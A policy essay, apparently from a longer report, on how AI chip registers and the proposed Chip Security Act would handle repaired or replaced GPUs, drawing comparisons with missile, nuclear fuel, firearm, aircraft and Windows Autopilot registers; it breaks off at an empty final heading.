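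A register of repaired accelerators needs fingerprints that stay recognizable for years. Tee and Happel did not test this, and they list transport, power cycling and temperature changes among the conditions that still need study. They suggest correcting for any change in the fingerprints or recording each GPU under a range of conditions at the start.

The effect of a repair is hard to predict without knowing what causes the differences between GPUs. Tee and Happel improved their program by trial and error because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about the chips' inner workings. The differences might come from slight variations in circuit speed. They might also come from each chip's layout, such as which cores the factory turned off and how far the remaining ones are from the counter.

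If the fingerprint comes mainly from differences in circuit speed, aging could change it. Transistors tend to slow down slightly with heavy use, and the most heavily used ones may slow down most. Such uneven slowing could change the finishing order, which a uniform slowdown might leave mostly intact. A GPU that had run for 20,000 hours might then match last year's record better than its original one. Inspectors could update the fingerprint at every visit, although this would be less reliable after a long gap between visits.

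If layout is the main cause, ordinary wear should matter less, but repairs inside the chip could matter more. The fingerprint might change suddenly if Blackwell's cache repair changed the path between the cores and the counter, or if turning off a memory channel changed where the GPU stores the counter. In either case, the same silicon might no longer match its earlier fingerprint.

A new board should have a less direct effect, because the cores and the counter's memory are in the package. But the board supplies power, and a repair may also bring a new heat sink, so the GPU could run at a different temperature or speed. Tee and Happel measured GPUs in a cloud provider's servers and did not move any of them to other boards, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the silicon from those of the module or the server.

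Researchers could test this by recording the fingerprints of a few H200s, swapping the modules between servers, and measuring them again. A repair depot could then measure fingerprints before and after moving a package to another board. To study disabled memory, researchers would need GPUs they could measure before and after the repair. They would also need untouched GPUs for comparison, since fingerprints might drift without any repair.

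If a repair changed the GPU's fingerprint, an inspector could use the device key to confirm that the GPU was the listed one, then record a new fingerprint. However, the new fingerprint would be only as trustworthy as the key check. If someone had copied the key to another device, the inspector could register that device's fingerprint under the original GPU's entry.

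## What do manufacturers' records and proposed chip registers say about repairs?

An inspector who reads a UUID or checks a signature learns little without an earlier record to compare it with. For a repaired accelerator, that record has to connect the die, the board that now carries it and the owner responsible for it. Several companies hold parts of this information. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's dies, should know which dies it made. Nvidia should know which dies went onto which modules, and Dell or Lenovo should know which modules went into which servers. After the sale, the owner usually knows more than any of these companies.

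Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep their records current, because they need to decide whether a failed GPU is under warranty. It is unclear whether Nvidia, Dell and Lenovo record the new serial numbers after every repair, or whether they would show those records to a regulator. Independent repair shops have little reason to report their work to any of them.

### TSMC's archive of chip IDs

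nacicankaya argues that TSMC very probably has an archive of the ECIDs, or similar numbers, of all the AI chips it has made, and that the company should protect this archive against later changes. The main worry is an insider. An employee helping smugglers could delete the diverted chips from the database, and access controls and backups might not stop someone who had a government's support. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometer process. That case was about copying information, not altering it, but it suggests that insiders are a realistic threat.

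TSMC would protect the archive by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short number calculated from all the IDs. Anyone could later check the archive against it. The calculation uses a Merkle tree, which combines values in pairs until only one, called the root, is left.

Suppose TSMC has made four dies with the IDs 12, 45, 78 and 33. This toy version combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

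| Values combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 45 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| 78 and 33 | 3 × 78 + 7 × 33 = 465 | 65 |
| 51 and 65 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 65 = 608 | 08 (the root) |

TSMC publishes only the root, 08. If an insider later changes 45 to 46 in the archive, the first result becomes 58 and the root becomes 29, which doesn't match the published 08.

The tree also lets TSMC prove that one die is in the archive without revealing the rest. Suppose an inspector finds die 45 in a warehouse. TSMC gives the inspector two numbers, 12 and 65. The inspector combines 12 with 45 to get 51, then 51 with 65 to get 08, which matches the published root. The inspector never sees 78 or 33. The proof stays short as the archive grows, because each extra number in the proof doubles the number of dies the tree can cover. For a million dies, TSMC would need to supply only 20 numbers.

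A real tree would use a hash function such as SHA-256 instead of the toy rule, which anyone could cheat by working out other IDs that give the same root. Its bottom row would hold hashes of the IDs rather than the IDs themselves. Someone might still be able to guess the IDs and check them against the hashes, because ECIDs are partly predictable. A production lot usually has 25 wafers, and a wafer has room for roughly 60 dies as large as an H100's, so someone who knew the lot number would need about 1,500 guesses to cover every die in the lot. TSMC could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash.

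The method is well tested elsewhere. According to nacicankaya, Certificate Transparency, a public log that helps catch fraudulent website certificates, has used the method for more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch of chips, without having to disclose the batch's size. This would cost almost nothing, and a commitment made now would be more credible than one made during a dispute.

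However, a root only shows whether someone has changed the archive since TSMC published the root. It can't reveal a chip that TSMC never entered in the archive. nacicankaya considers such omissions unlikely for existing chips, since TSMC would have had to start making secret chips before governments had much interest in them. If TSMC lost the archive, nobody could rebuild it from the root.

The commitment records only which dies TSMC made. Suppose dies 45 and 78 become the two compute dies of one B300. The tree doesn't link them, and it has no entry for the module, the server or the owner. If a repair depot moves the package to another board in 2028, the root is still 08. Repairs therefore can't make the record out of date, but an inspector can't use it to work out what a repair changed.

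The archive wouldn't give an exact count of accelerators either, because some dies fail after wafer test, for example during package assembly, and their IDs would stay in the archive. Dividing the number of dies by the number of compute dies in each accelerator model would therefore give an upper limit on the number of accelerators.

nacicankaya regards the harder question as where the chips went, and points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin as a way to connect the two. In that scheme, each company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it hands the chip on, which creates a trail from the factory to the data center. A register could extend the trail to repair depots. A depot that moved a package would sign a statement with the ECID, the old board's serial number and the new one, and an inspector could then follow the die from one board to the other.

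### Signed parts lists

AMD's provenance service lets customers look up a manufacturing record called a hardware bill of materials, a structured list of what a product contains and where it came from. AMD signs the record cryptographically, and it follows a framework from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

A customer can also submit a record received from someone else for AMD to check against its own files. This would help an inspector, because an owner could easily make up a convincing parts list.

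AMD's signature proves that the company issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the hardware still matches it. This makes little difference for the silicon, because a die's lot and wafer never change. AMD says its tracing runs from the design to "finished silicon", so the present records end before the chip reaches a board. Repairs will matter more once the service covers larger assemblies. If a record listed a package and its module's serial number, and a depot moved the package to another module, the signature would still be valid but the record would be wrong. AMD doesn't say whether it would issue a new record after a repair.

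The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards for computers, has a format that allows for changed parts. Its platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's components that gives each one's type, manufacturer, model and often serial number. It can also mark a component as field-replaceable. The certificate is linked to the computer's trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key, so that nobody can pass off one machine's list as another's. A buyer runs a program that reads which components are present and compares them with the list.

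To record later changes, the group defines a delta platform certificate, which refers to the original certificate and lists only the differences, marking each component as added, modified or removed. Suppose a server's original certificate lists GPUs 1 to 8, and a technician replaces GPU 5 with GPU 9. The delta certificate would mark GPU 5 as removed and GPU 9 as added. Anyone with both certificates could work out that the server should now contain GPUs 1 to 4 and 6 to 9. After ten repairs, the reader would apply ten deltas in order.

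This is close to what an inventory needs after a module swap, but it has some weaknesses for tracking accelerators. The certificates are tied to the computer, so the delta shows that GPU 5 was removed but not where it went. A depot that moved GPU 5's package to another board would have to record the move elsewhere. A delta is also only as reliable as its signer, and if the owner could issue one without an outside check, it would just be the owner's own account, signed.

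The link to the TPM is a problem when the TPM is replaced. A tray swap in a GB300 rack can replace the whole computer along with its four GPUs, so the new tray would need its own certificate, and the register would have to link that certificate to the old one. It is unclear how many makers of AI servers issue delta certificates after repairs, or whether their original certificates list every GPU.

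### Registers that follow owners

Most proposals for a chip register focus on manufacture and sale. Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed a US register shortly before the 2024 election. Manufacturers would register each high-end chip, and companies would then report transfers. Registration would be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government could work with two or three companies. Reporting of transfers between two foreign companies would be much harder to enforce, since the United States would have to expand its claim to regulate goods made abroad with American technology.

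The proposal's summary has no requirement to report repairs, so whether one is reported would depend largely on what counts as a transfer. If an owner sends a failed H100 to Nvidia under warranty and receives a different one, there have been two transfers, one to Nvidia and one to the owner, but a clerk who thinks of the exchange as a repair might report neither. If an independent depot put a new package on the old board and returned it to the same owner, there might be no transfer of the finished module to report, even though all the silicon had changed.

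Another design, for an international register run by a non-profit body, covers the end of a chip's life in more detail. Owners would report chips that were destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen, and large losses could lead to an investigation. These reports would not cover chips that break and are then repaired and returned to use. The design indirectly addresses one form of repair by requiring any key that identifies the chip to be on the same die as the processor. A separate security chip on the board would be easier to swap.

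Under the same design, the chip's developer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the price, and the current owner would get it back over five years if the registration stayed accurate. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned in five payments of $400. If the chip failed after the first payment and was replaced under warranty, the register's rules would need to specify whether the remaining $1,600 belonged to the old chip or the new one. If reporting the failure meant losing that money, the owner would have a reason not to report it.

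The 2025 verification proposals could also miss a repair. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes updating the register at every sale, but that wouldn't necessarily record a repair. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts a dead chip until its certified destruction, but its updates are 90 days apart, so a repair could begin and end between them. Suppose a module fails on day 5 and returns on day 80 with the same serial number but a different package. If the register records only serial numbers and locations, the entries for day 0 and day 90 will be identical.

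The newest of these studies, *Tracking AI Chips*, is about location. Published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it recommends checking exported chips with timed signals to trusted servers and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious cases. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explains in an interview with Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signals did. Inventory management tools, which might seem suited to recording repairs, failed the team's test for security.

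CSET also recommends that a single organization know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. This could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip's designer or a trusted third party. The recommendation would work well for repairs if the organization were also told about them. Otherwise, a GPU at a repair depot would appear to be in the wrong place. If a country had 100,000 registered GPUs and 1% of them went to a depot each year, repairs would cause 1,000 false alerts a year, and smugglers could claim that a diverted GPU was out for repair.

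A dead GPU can't sign a report or answer a timed signal, so from a distance it looks the same as one that a smuggler has unplugged. A replacement GPU can answer correctly from the right building, but the register will still be wrong if it lists only the GPU that failed.

### What the Chip Security Act counts as a chip

The Chip Security Act, a proposed U.S. law, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version as a House amendment dated June 28, 2026. It is unclear whether the House adopted it, and the final law may be worded differently.

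Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) regulates what it calls a "covered integrated circuit product" rather than a "chip". The term means an integrated circuit, a computer or another product in certain export-control categories. The definition excludes central processors, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centers.

This definition suits export controls, because a smuggler may ship a bare module or a complete server. It works less well for counting, because an eight-GPU server can be a covered product and so can each GPU inside it. The same server could therefore count as anywhere from one to nine products, or possibly ten if the baseboard is also counted.

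The same ambiguity affects repair. If the server is the covered product and a technician replaces one H100, the server has a new part but is presumably still the same product. If the H100 is the product, the technician has replaced one product with another. Huizenga's text has no rule for choosing between these readings or for deciding when a product with replaced parts is still the same one.

The text would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered products, including "the location and current end-user of each such product". This would be a national register of exported chips, but the text doesn't specify an identifier for them. The department could also demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. Repair isn't on that list. The department could probably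 demand information from a depot that also sold refurbished modules, but one that only repaired modules for their owners might not have to provide any.

Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, argues that the record should be mandatory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Rehman also objects that the bill's audits are "periodic" instead of random, since an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. Repairs make this problem worse because an owner with a month's notice could send away the modules hardest to explain and describe them all as faulty.

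The department could choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and a repair would affect each differently. The effects in the last column are inferences, since Huizenga's text doesn't describe them.

| Mechanism in Huizenga's text | What it would check | Likely effect of a failed and replaced GPU |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | Whether the product is at its approved destination | The failed GPU is missing and the replacement is unlisted |
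| Statements by a trusted company | Whether all its products are accounted for | The company has to account for both GPUs, including the one at the depot |
| Timed signals to a trusted server | Whether the product is roughly where it should be | The failed GPU stops answering and the replacement answers under its own identity |
| Other methods that the department accepts | Whether anyone has diverted the product | Depends on the method |

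The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States. A failed GPU returned to an American depot would therefore no longer be covered, but it would be covered again if the depot exported it after repair. A spare module shipped abroad to replace it would also be an export, so it would need its own security mechanism. The department would in effect see two shipments, and the Act would not require anyone to record that one GPU had replaced the other.

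### Could a repair count as tampering?

Huizenga's text mentions repair twice. One mention is about repairing the security mechanism, not the chip. Commerce may require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may legally be, but it has to allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair the chip security mechanism". A company whose GPU stopped answering signals would therefore have some time to find out why, though the text doesn't specify how many days.

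The other mention concerns companies that vouch for their own chips. To use this option, an American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. For repair, this applies to work "conducted by or under the direct supervision of" the company or its subsidiaries. That wording could mean that the company must carry out or supervise all repairs, or that it must certify only the ones it does carry out or supervise.

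The difference matters because most owners don't repair their own GPUs. Suppose an American cloud company in Singapore sends a failed GB300 tray to the server maker's depot. On the stricter reading, the company couldn't use this option for the tray's four GPUs unless its own staff supervised the work. On the looser reading, the certificate doesn't cover the repair, so nobody vouches for the GPUs when they are least supervised. Even then, the company might struggle to claim "continuous" control over a tray in someone else's workshop.

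Under the reporting rule, reports could cover cases with evidence of tampering, including "efforts to disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent chip security mechanisms". These are all deliberate acts against the mechanisms. A technician who replaces a power component isn't attempting any of them, so an ordinary repair probably wouldn't count. However, the word "including" means the list isn't complete, and the text has no exception for repairs.

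Without the repair record, an honest repair could look like tampering. When a depot moves a package to another board, an inspector may find a known UUID with the wrong serial number. Nvidia's HBM3 memory repair produced mismatched measurements that a customer could mistake for a break-in. A depot might also remove a security mechanism in a GPU's firmware by reloading that firmware. In each case, the physical evidence would be much the same whether the purpose was repair or disguise, so an inspector would need the repair record to tell which it was.

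The Commerce Department could deal with this in its regulations, for example by listing routine repairs and requiring a report of the identifiers before and after each one. However, it is now less certain that the regulations will include any reporting. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, required a final rule that "includes a reporting requirement", but under Huizenga's June text the rule "may include" one.

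### Supporters, opponents and the bill's progress

Supporters regard the Act as a modest step. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that nobody knows where the most important chips go and that the Act is a practical way to find out. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, answers fears of surveillance by saying that companies would hold the location data and would contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a fair description of the reporting system, but Huizenga's text would also allow the government to keep its own record of every exported chip.

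Critics are more worried about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Act involves no such access to encrypted data. Under Huizenga's text, the Act also can't be read as an order to require kill switches, or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Critics could reasonably answer that engineers might still create vulnerabilities by accident.

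The other objection is that location checks won't work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

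Foster's account is believable because Nvidia had already announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in.

In July, *Tech* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) carried a report that the Act and two other chip bills would be added to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The Act was still under consideration for that bill in mid-November. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The text of the defense bill was due within days.

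The Act isn't law as of December 5. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. If the president signed the Act in mid-December with the deadlines in Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have until about September 2027 to propose regulations and until December 2027 to finish them. Any rule on repairs would probably have to come from that process.

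Foster wants to go further and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A technician who replaced a failed GPU would need a license for the new one before the server could use it. The bill would have to specify whether the old GPU's license transferred to its replacement or stayed with the failed module in case a depot repaired it.

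## How do other registers decide whether a repaired object is the same one?

Huizenga's text has no rule for a chip product whose parts have changed, but arms inspectors, nuclear regulators, gunsmiths, aircraft mechanics and IT departments have dealt with this problem for decades in their own registers. They have settled on different rules, and most of those rules have failed in ways that could also happen with AI accelerators.

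### Missiles and their first stages

START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, required identifiers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on mobile launchers, presumably the missiles that a country could most easily show to inspectors twice. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier as a non-repeating production number, which the inspected country applies to its own missiles using its own technology.

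A mobile missile is usually hidden inside a launch canister. For missiles that already existed when the treaty was signed, START required a number only on the canister. Missiles that left the factory later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, the bottom section that fires first. The country had to report the two numbers as a linked pair and could not change either. Inspectors normally read the number on the canister. They read the one on the first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or when the missile was taken out for destruction.

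The linked pair could expose a swapped missile. If a country had put a different missile into an old canister, the canister's number would still have matched the list. With a newer missile, the wrong first stage would have been discovered when the missile was destroyed, if not before.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, extended the identifiers to all ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, a missile's number goes on the first stage and "shall not be changed". The country copies the number onto any canister or container and, once the missile is deployed, onto its launcher or a spot nearby.

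The treaty's counting rules are also based on the first stage. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that when a country stores a type of missile in separate stages, each first stage counts as one missile. This applies to all existing American types. A warehouse with ten first stages and four second stages therefore counts as holding ten missiles, and one with only second stages counts as holding none. This implies that a missile keeps its identity when its second stage is replaced, but not when its first stage is.

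A repair changes a missile's status in the database but not its number. When a crew takes a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, both become "non-deployed", and the country has five days to notify the other side. The missile's entry stays open during the maintenance. An empty canister stays in the database too, because under the treaty a canister is presumed to hold a missile until the missile has been launched or removed for elimination. This is the same kind of precaution as counting a broken chip until inspectors certify its destruction.

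START had a five-day rule as well. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required a notice about a mobile missile to include its identifier, the date and the location. A register with such notices would have recorded the repair that began on day 5 and ended on day 80, between two quarterly updates.

The known difficulty with these identifiers was minor and concerned where to display them. A submarine's missile sits in a launch tube, and the treaty required its number "directly on" the launcher during an inspection. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013), the two countries agreed to accept a sign on a stand or cone next to the hatch. An inspector who reads the sign still depends on the inspected country to have put the right number on it. The arrangement lasted until February 2026, when the five-year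 extension covered in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* ran out.

### Fuel assemblies and loose rods

A nuclear fuel assembly is a bundle of long metal tubes, called rods, that hold uranium pellets. Each assembly has a serial number on its upper end, so inspectors can count and identify assemblies in a storage pool. When a rod leaks, a technician can replace it with a sound rod or a solid steel one and return the assembly to the reactor. The assembly keeps its serial number even though it now holds a different amount of uranium.

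Nuclear material accounts can track a fuel assembly through a repair because they record quantities of material as well as serial numbers. Under the safeguards agreements that countries sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency, operators account for material in batches, and one assembly can be a batch. If a technician removes two rods from an assembly of 49, each containing 4 kilograms of uranium, the operator reduces the assembly's entry from 196 to 188 kilograms and opens a new entry for the two rods with 8 kilograms, so the total is unchanged.

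This works only while someone maintains the new entry. At Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, technicians took an assembly apart in 1972 and left out two rods when they later put it back together. Records from 1979 and 1980 placed them in the storage pool, but later records omitted them. The plant's owner noticed the discrepancy in 2000 while checking its records before decommissioning the reactor. A long search failed to find the rods, and investigators concluded that they had most likely gone to a low-level radioactive waste site by mistake. In 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the owner $288,000.

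For about twenty years, a count of the assemblies at Millstone would have shown no discrepancy, because no assembly was missing. A chip register that listed GB300 trays instead of GPUs could have the same problem. If a depot replaced a GPU in a tray, the tray's entry would still look correct, but the removed GPU would have no entry.

### Firearms and the receiver

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a gun's frame or receiver, which houses key parts of the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself, and requires licensed manufacturers to mark it with a serial number. An owner can therefore replace the barrel, stock and trigger and still legally have the same gun. But a new receiver is a new firearm, even if every other part comes from the old gun.

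A customer who sends a gun to a licensed gunsmith or manufacturer for repair can get it back, or receive a replacement of the same kind, without filling in the federal purchase form. The business generally still has to log the gun that came in and the one that went out. A chip register could treat a warranty exchange the same way. The owner would skip the sale paperwork, but the depot would record both serial numbers.

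The rule depends on people agreeing which part is the receiver, and they disagreed about the AR-15, the most popular American rifle. The old federal definition described a part that houses the hammer, bolt and firing mechanism and usually has threads for the barrel. The AR-15 splits these features between two halves. The lower half holds the hammer and trigger, and the upper half holds the bolt and attaches to the barrel. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had long regarded the lower half as the receiver, but some federal judges found that it didn't fit the definition and threw out charges. In 2022 the ATF rewrote the definition and explicitly named the AR-15's lower half.

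The dispute suggests that a chip register should name the part that determines identity for each model, especially for models with two compute dies, such as the B300.

The other weakness is that people can make receivers at home. Companies sold nearly finished receivers without serial numbers, which buyers completed to produce untraceable "ghost guns". The 2022 rule also covers some of these products, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a broad challenge in March 2025. Accelerators don't have this problem, because nobody can finish a compute die at home.

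### Aircraft and the data plate

*Marking of products*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to identify each aircraft with a fireproof metal plate on the outside of the fuselage, where a person on the ground can read it. The plate gives the builder's name, the model and the serial number, among other details.

The eCFR's *Identification data* limits who may remove an aircraft's identification plate. A person doing authorized maintenance can take it off when the work requires it, but nobody may then install it on any aircraft "other than the one from which it was removed". After a mechanic has replaced most of an aircraft, it is hard to decide whether it is still the same one.

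The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a jet engine as the same engine after its modules are replaced. These modules include the fan, the compressor and the turbine, and the engine's identification plate is attached to one of them. According to the FAA's *Installation, Removal, or Change of Identification Data and Identification Plates* (2010), a mechanic who replaces that module should move the plate to the new one, because the plate identifies the engine and not the module, and has to record the change. Operators should keep one continuous history for the engine even if "every module may have been replaced any number of times".

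An engine can therefore be the same one even if none of its original modules remain. This makes sense because the engine's identity mainly connects it to its maintenance records. Mechanics need to know which modifications an engine has had, which mandatory repairs are complete and which parts are close to the end of their permitted life.

The FAA worried that a mechanic might send a damaged module away with the engine's plate still on it, or install a replacement module that carries another engine's plate. If two engines exchange plates this way, both lose their identity, because neither plate leads to the right history. A server technician could make a similar mistake by leaving the old serial number on a system board that goes out for refurbishment.

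Whole aircraft are treated more strictly. Shackelford's *Thinking About Swapping Data Plates Between Two Aircraft*, from a law firm, gives an example. A company called Tre Aviation bought a Bell 206B helicopter, number 3570, that had no data plate, and failed to get one from Bell. It later bought another 206B, number 3282, that had a plate but lacked an engine and many other parts, and whose fuselage turned out to be corroded beyond repair.

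The company replaced 3282's fuselage and tail boom with those of 3570, kept 3282's plate and registration number, and described the work as a repair of 3282. Apart from the plate, the company reused only two engine cowlings, a particle separator and some small parts from 3282. An inspector working on the FAA's behalf issued an airworthiness certificate. The FAA revoked it after the mechanic, Robert Mace, told other inspectors what he had done.

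The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, decided that the helicopter was 3570 with the plate, registration number and a few parts from 3282. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in *TRE Aviation Administration v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2017), agreeing that the work was neither maintenance nor repair and that this "is not the same aircraft". The ruling doesn't set a precedent, but it shows that a plate can't preserve an aircraft's identity when almost nothing else remains.

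An engine keeps its identity through any number of new modules, but the helicopter lost its identity with a new fuselage, and it's hard to see a sharp line between the two cases. One difference is that Tre Aviation changed nearly everything at once, while an engine normally gets its new modules over many years, with a record of each change. The fuselage also came from a helicopter that had its own identity, whereas the FAA approves engine modules only as parts of a complete engine. Neither rule sets a percentage of parts that must remain. Shackelford expects the facts of each case to decide whether the work was a repair or a rebuild.

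That may be acceptable for helicopters, but an inspector who has to check thousands of accelerators can't hold a hearing for each one. A depot that fits a different package to an H100's old board would be doing much the same thing Tre Aviation did.

Data plates also turn up on the wrong aircraft when no one claims to have made a repair. The FAA has warned about helicopter parts that sellers presented as coming from a civil aircraft registered as N536T. According to a complaint, someone had brought a foreign Bell 206B to Miami, probably from Venezuela, and fitted it with N536T's data plate, certificates and markings. The parts came from this helicopter, whose origin is unknown, so buyers were given a false history for them.

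Scrapped aircraft are one source of spare plates. When the FAA authorizes a replacement plate, the office involved copies and destroys the old one and puts a letter in the aircraft's permanent file, at least under the older order in the FAA's *8130.2F Data Plate Replacement*. But the FAA's *Destroyed and Scrapped Aircraft* says the owner of a scrapped aircraft doesn't have to hand in its plate. A genuine plate can therefore outlast its aircraft, just as a genuine serial-number sticker can outlast a scrapped GPU.

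### Windows computers and the motherboard

Windows Autopilot is a Microsoft service that organizations use to set up computers remotely. When an employee turns on a new laptop and connects it to the internet, Microsoft looks up which organization has registered it and shows that organization's sign-in page.

Microsoft's *Windows Autopilot FAQ* states that Windows computers have no single unique identifier. Autopilot instead recognizes each machine by a "hardware hash", a block of data about several parts of the computer. It includes the machine's UUID, the address of its network card, the serial number of its disk and details of its TPM, the security chip.

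According to Microsoft, a computer registered in Autopilot becomes "a new device" if its motherboard or TPM is replaced, but probably not if one network card is. Microsoft still recommends generating a new hash after any hardware change. To replace a motherboard, the organization has to remove the computer from Autopilot, swap the board, generate a new hash and register the computer again.

Many customers skipped the first step. Dell's *Solving the Autopilot Motherboard Repair Challenge* explains that they didn't think of a repaired computer as new, because its Dell serial number hadn't changed. Their view was reasonable, but the repaired computer was the same machine in Dell's register and a new one in Microsoft's.

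Forgotten registrations caused trouble for whoever received the old motherboard next. Suppose company A sends in a laptop and gets it back with a new motherboard. Dell repairs the old board and later fits it in a laptop that belongs to company B. When an employee of company B sets up the repaired laptop, company A's sign-in page appears. Refurbishing the board can't prevent this because the registration is in Microsoft's cloud. In the past, company B had to prove to Microsoft that it owned the laptop, which could take several days.

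Other manufacturers have the same problem. Lenovo's *Microsoft Windows Autopilot FAQ and Troubleshooting Guide* confirms that a board Lenovo has repaired can still be linked to an earlier customer. Dell's *Deregister Microsoft Autopilot Before Repairing the Motherboard or Replacing the System* says that the registration "follows the motherboard unless it is deregistered".

Microsoft's *Return of key functionality for Windows Autopilot sign-in and deployment experience* (2022) announced that computers with replaced parts could re-enroll automatically. According to *Autopilot motherboard replacements deregistration procedure*, by the software vendor Patch My PC, the service accepted a computer's new hash in place of the old one if the computer was still active in the organization's account. The service no longer does this, and since March 2024 Microsoft has told administrators to delete the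 old record and register the computer again. Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot* attributes the end of automatic re-enrollment to unspecified issues that Microsoft ran into.

Automatic updates would be riskier in a chip register. If the register accepted a new identifier under an existing entry whenever an owner reported a repair, the owner could sell a working GPU, install another and report the swap as a repair.

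Dell found a better remedy, which is to remove the old board's registration itself. It now does this routinely when it replaces a motherboard under warranty, without waiting for the customer. This makes sense because Dell knows the board has changed and has the old one. But the remedy covers only boards fitted at the factory. If a customer registered a replacement board after an earlier repair, only that customer or Microsoft can remove that registration.

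The service also checks for duplicates. Dell explains that if company B tries to register a board that still belongs to company A, the attempt fails with an error code for a device assigned to another organization. An AI chip register could detect a refurbished GPU with two entries in the same way if all owners used one database and the clerks recorded an identifier that survives refurbishment.

### A part, a label or a history

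The five registers decide identity in three ways, sometimes combining them. In the first, identity follows a designated part, such as a missile's first stage or a gun's receiver. Autopilot comes close to this, since the motherboard and the TPM matter more than the other components. In the second, identity follows a label, such as an aircraft's data plate, which a mechanic can move during a repair. In the third, identity follows a recorded history. Nuclear accounting works this way for uranium, as do the FAA's rules for engines, although an engine also needs its plate.

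| Register | What carries the identity | If a repair replaces it | If a repair replaces something else | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | The numbered first stage | A different missile | The same missile | Inspectors often have to rely on a copy of the number |
| Fuel assemblies | The assembly's number and the account of its material | The old assembly and its rods still need entries | The same assembly, with a separate entry for any removed rod | Two rods dropped out of Millstone's records |
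| Firearms | The frame or receiver | A new firearm | The same firearm | Disputes over which part is the receiver, and homemade receivers without numbers |
| Aircraft | The data plate and the records it leads to | The plate moves to the new part, unless nearly all of the aircraft is new | The same aircraft | Owners put plates on other aircraft |
| Windows computers | Mainly the motherboard and TPM | A new device | For one network card, probably the same device | Old registrations follow refurbished boards |

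Tying an object's identity to one designated part gives the clearest answer after a repair, because an inspector only has to check whether that part is still there. But the part can be reused in another machine, as refurbished motherboards are, so someone has to close the old entry when the part is removed.

Labels are cheap and easy to read, but people can move them. The FAA tries to control this by restricting who may remove a plate, but the inspector who approved Tre Aviation's helicopter evidently didn't notice that its plate came from another one. A label is much more useful when someone compares it with a number inside the object, as START allowed for newer missiles.

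A recorded history can handle any repair, however complicated, as long as someone writes it down. But its errors can also last the longest. An inspector can find a moved label, but at Millstone the only visible sign of the error was a line missing from later records.

### What carries over to accelerators

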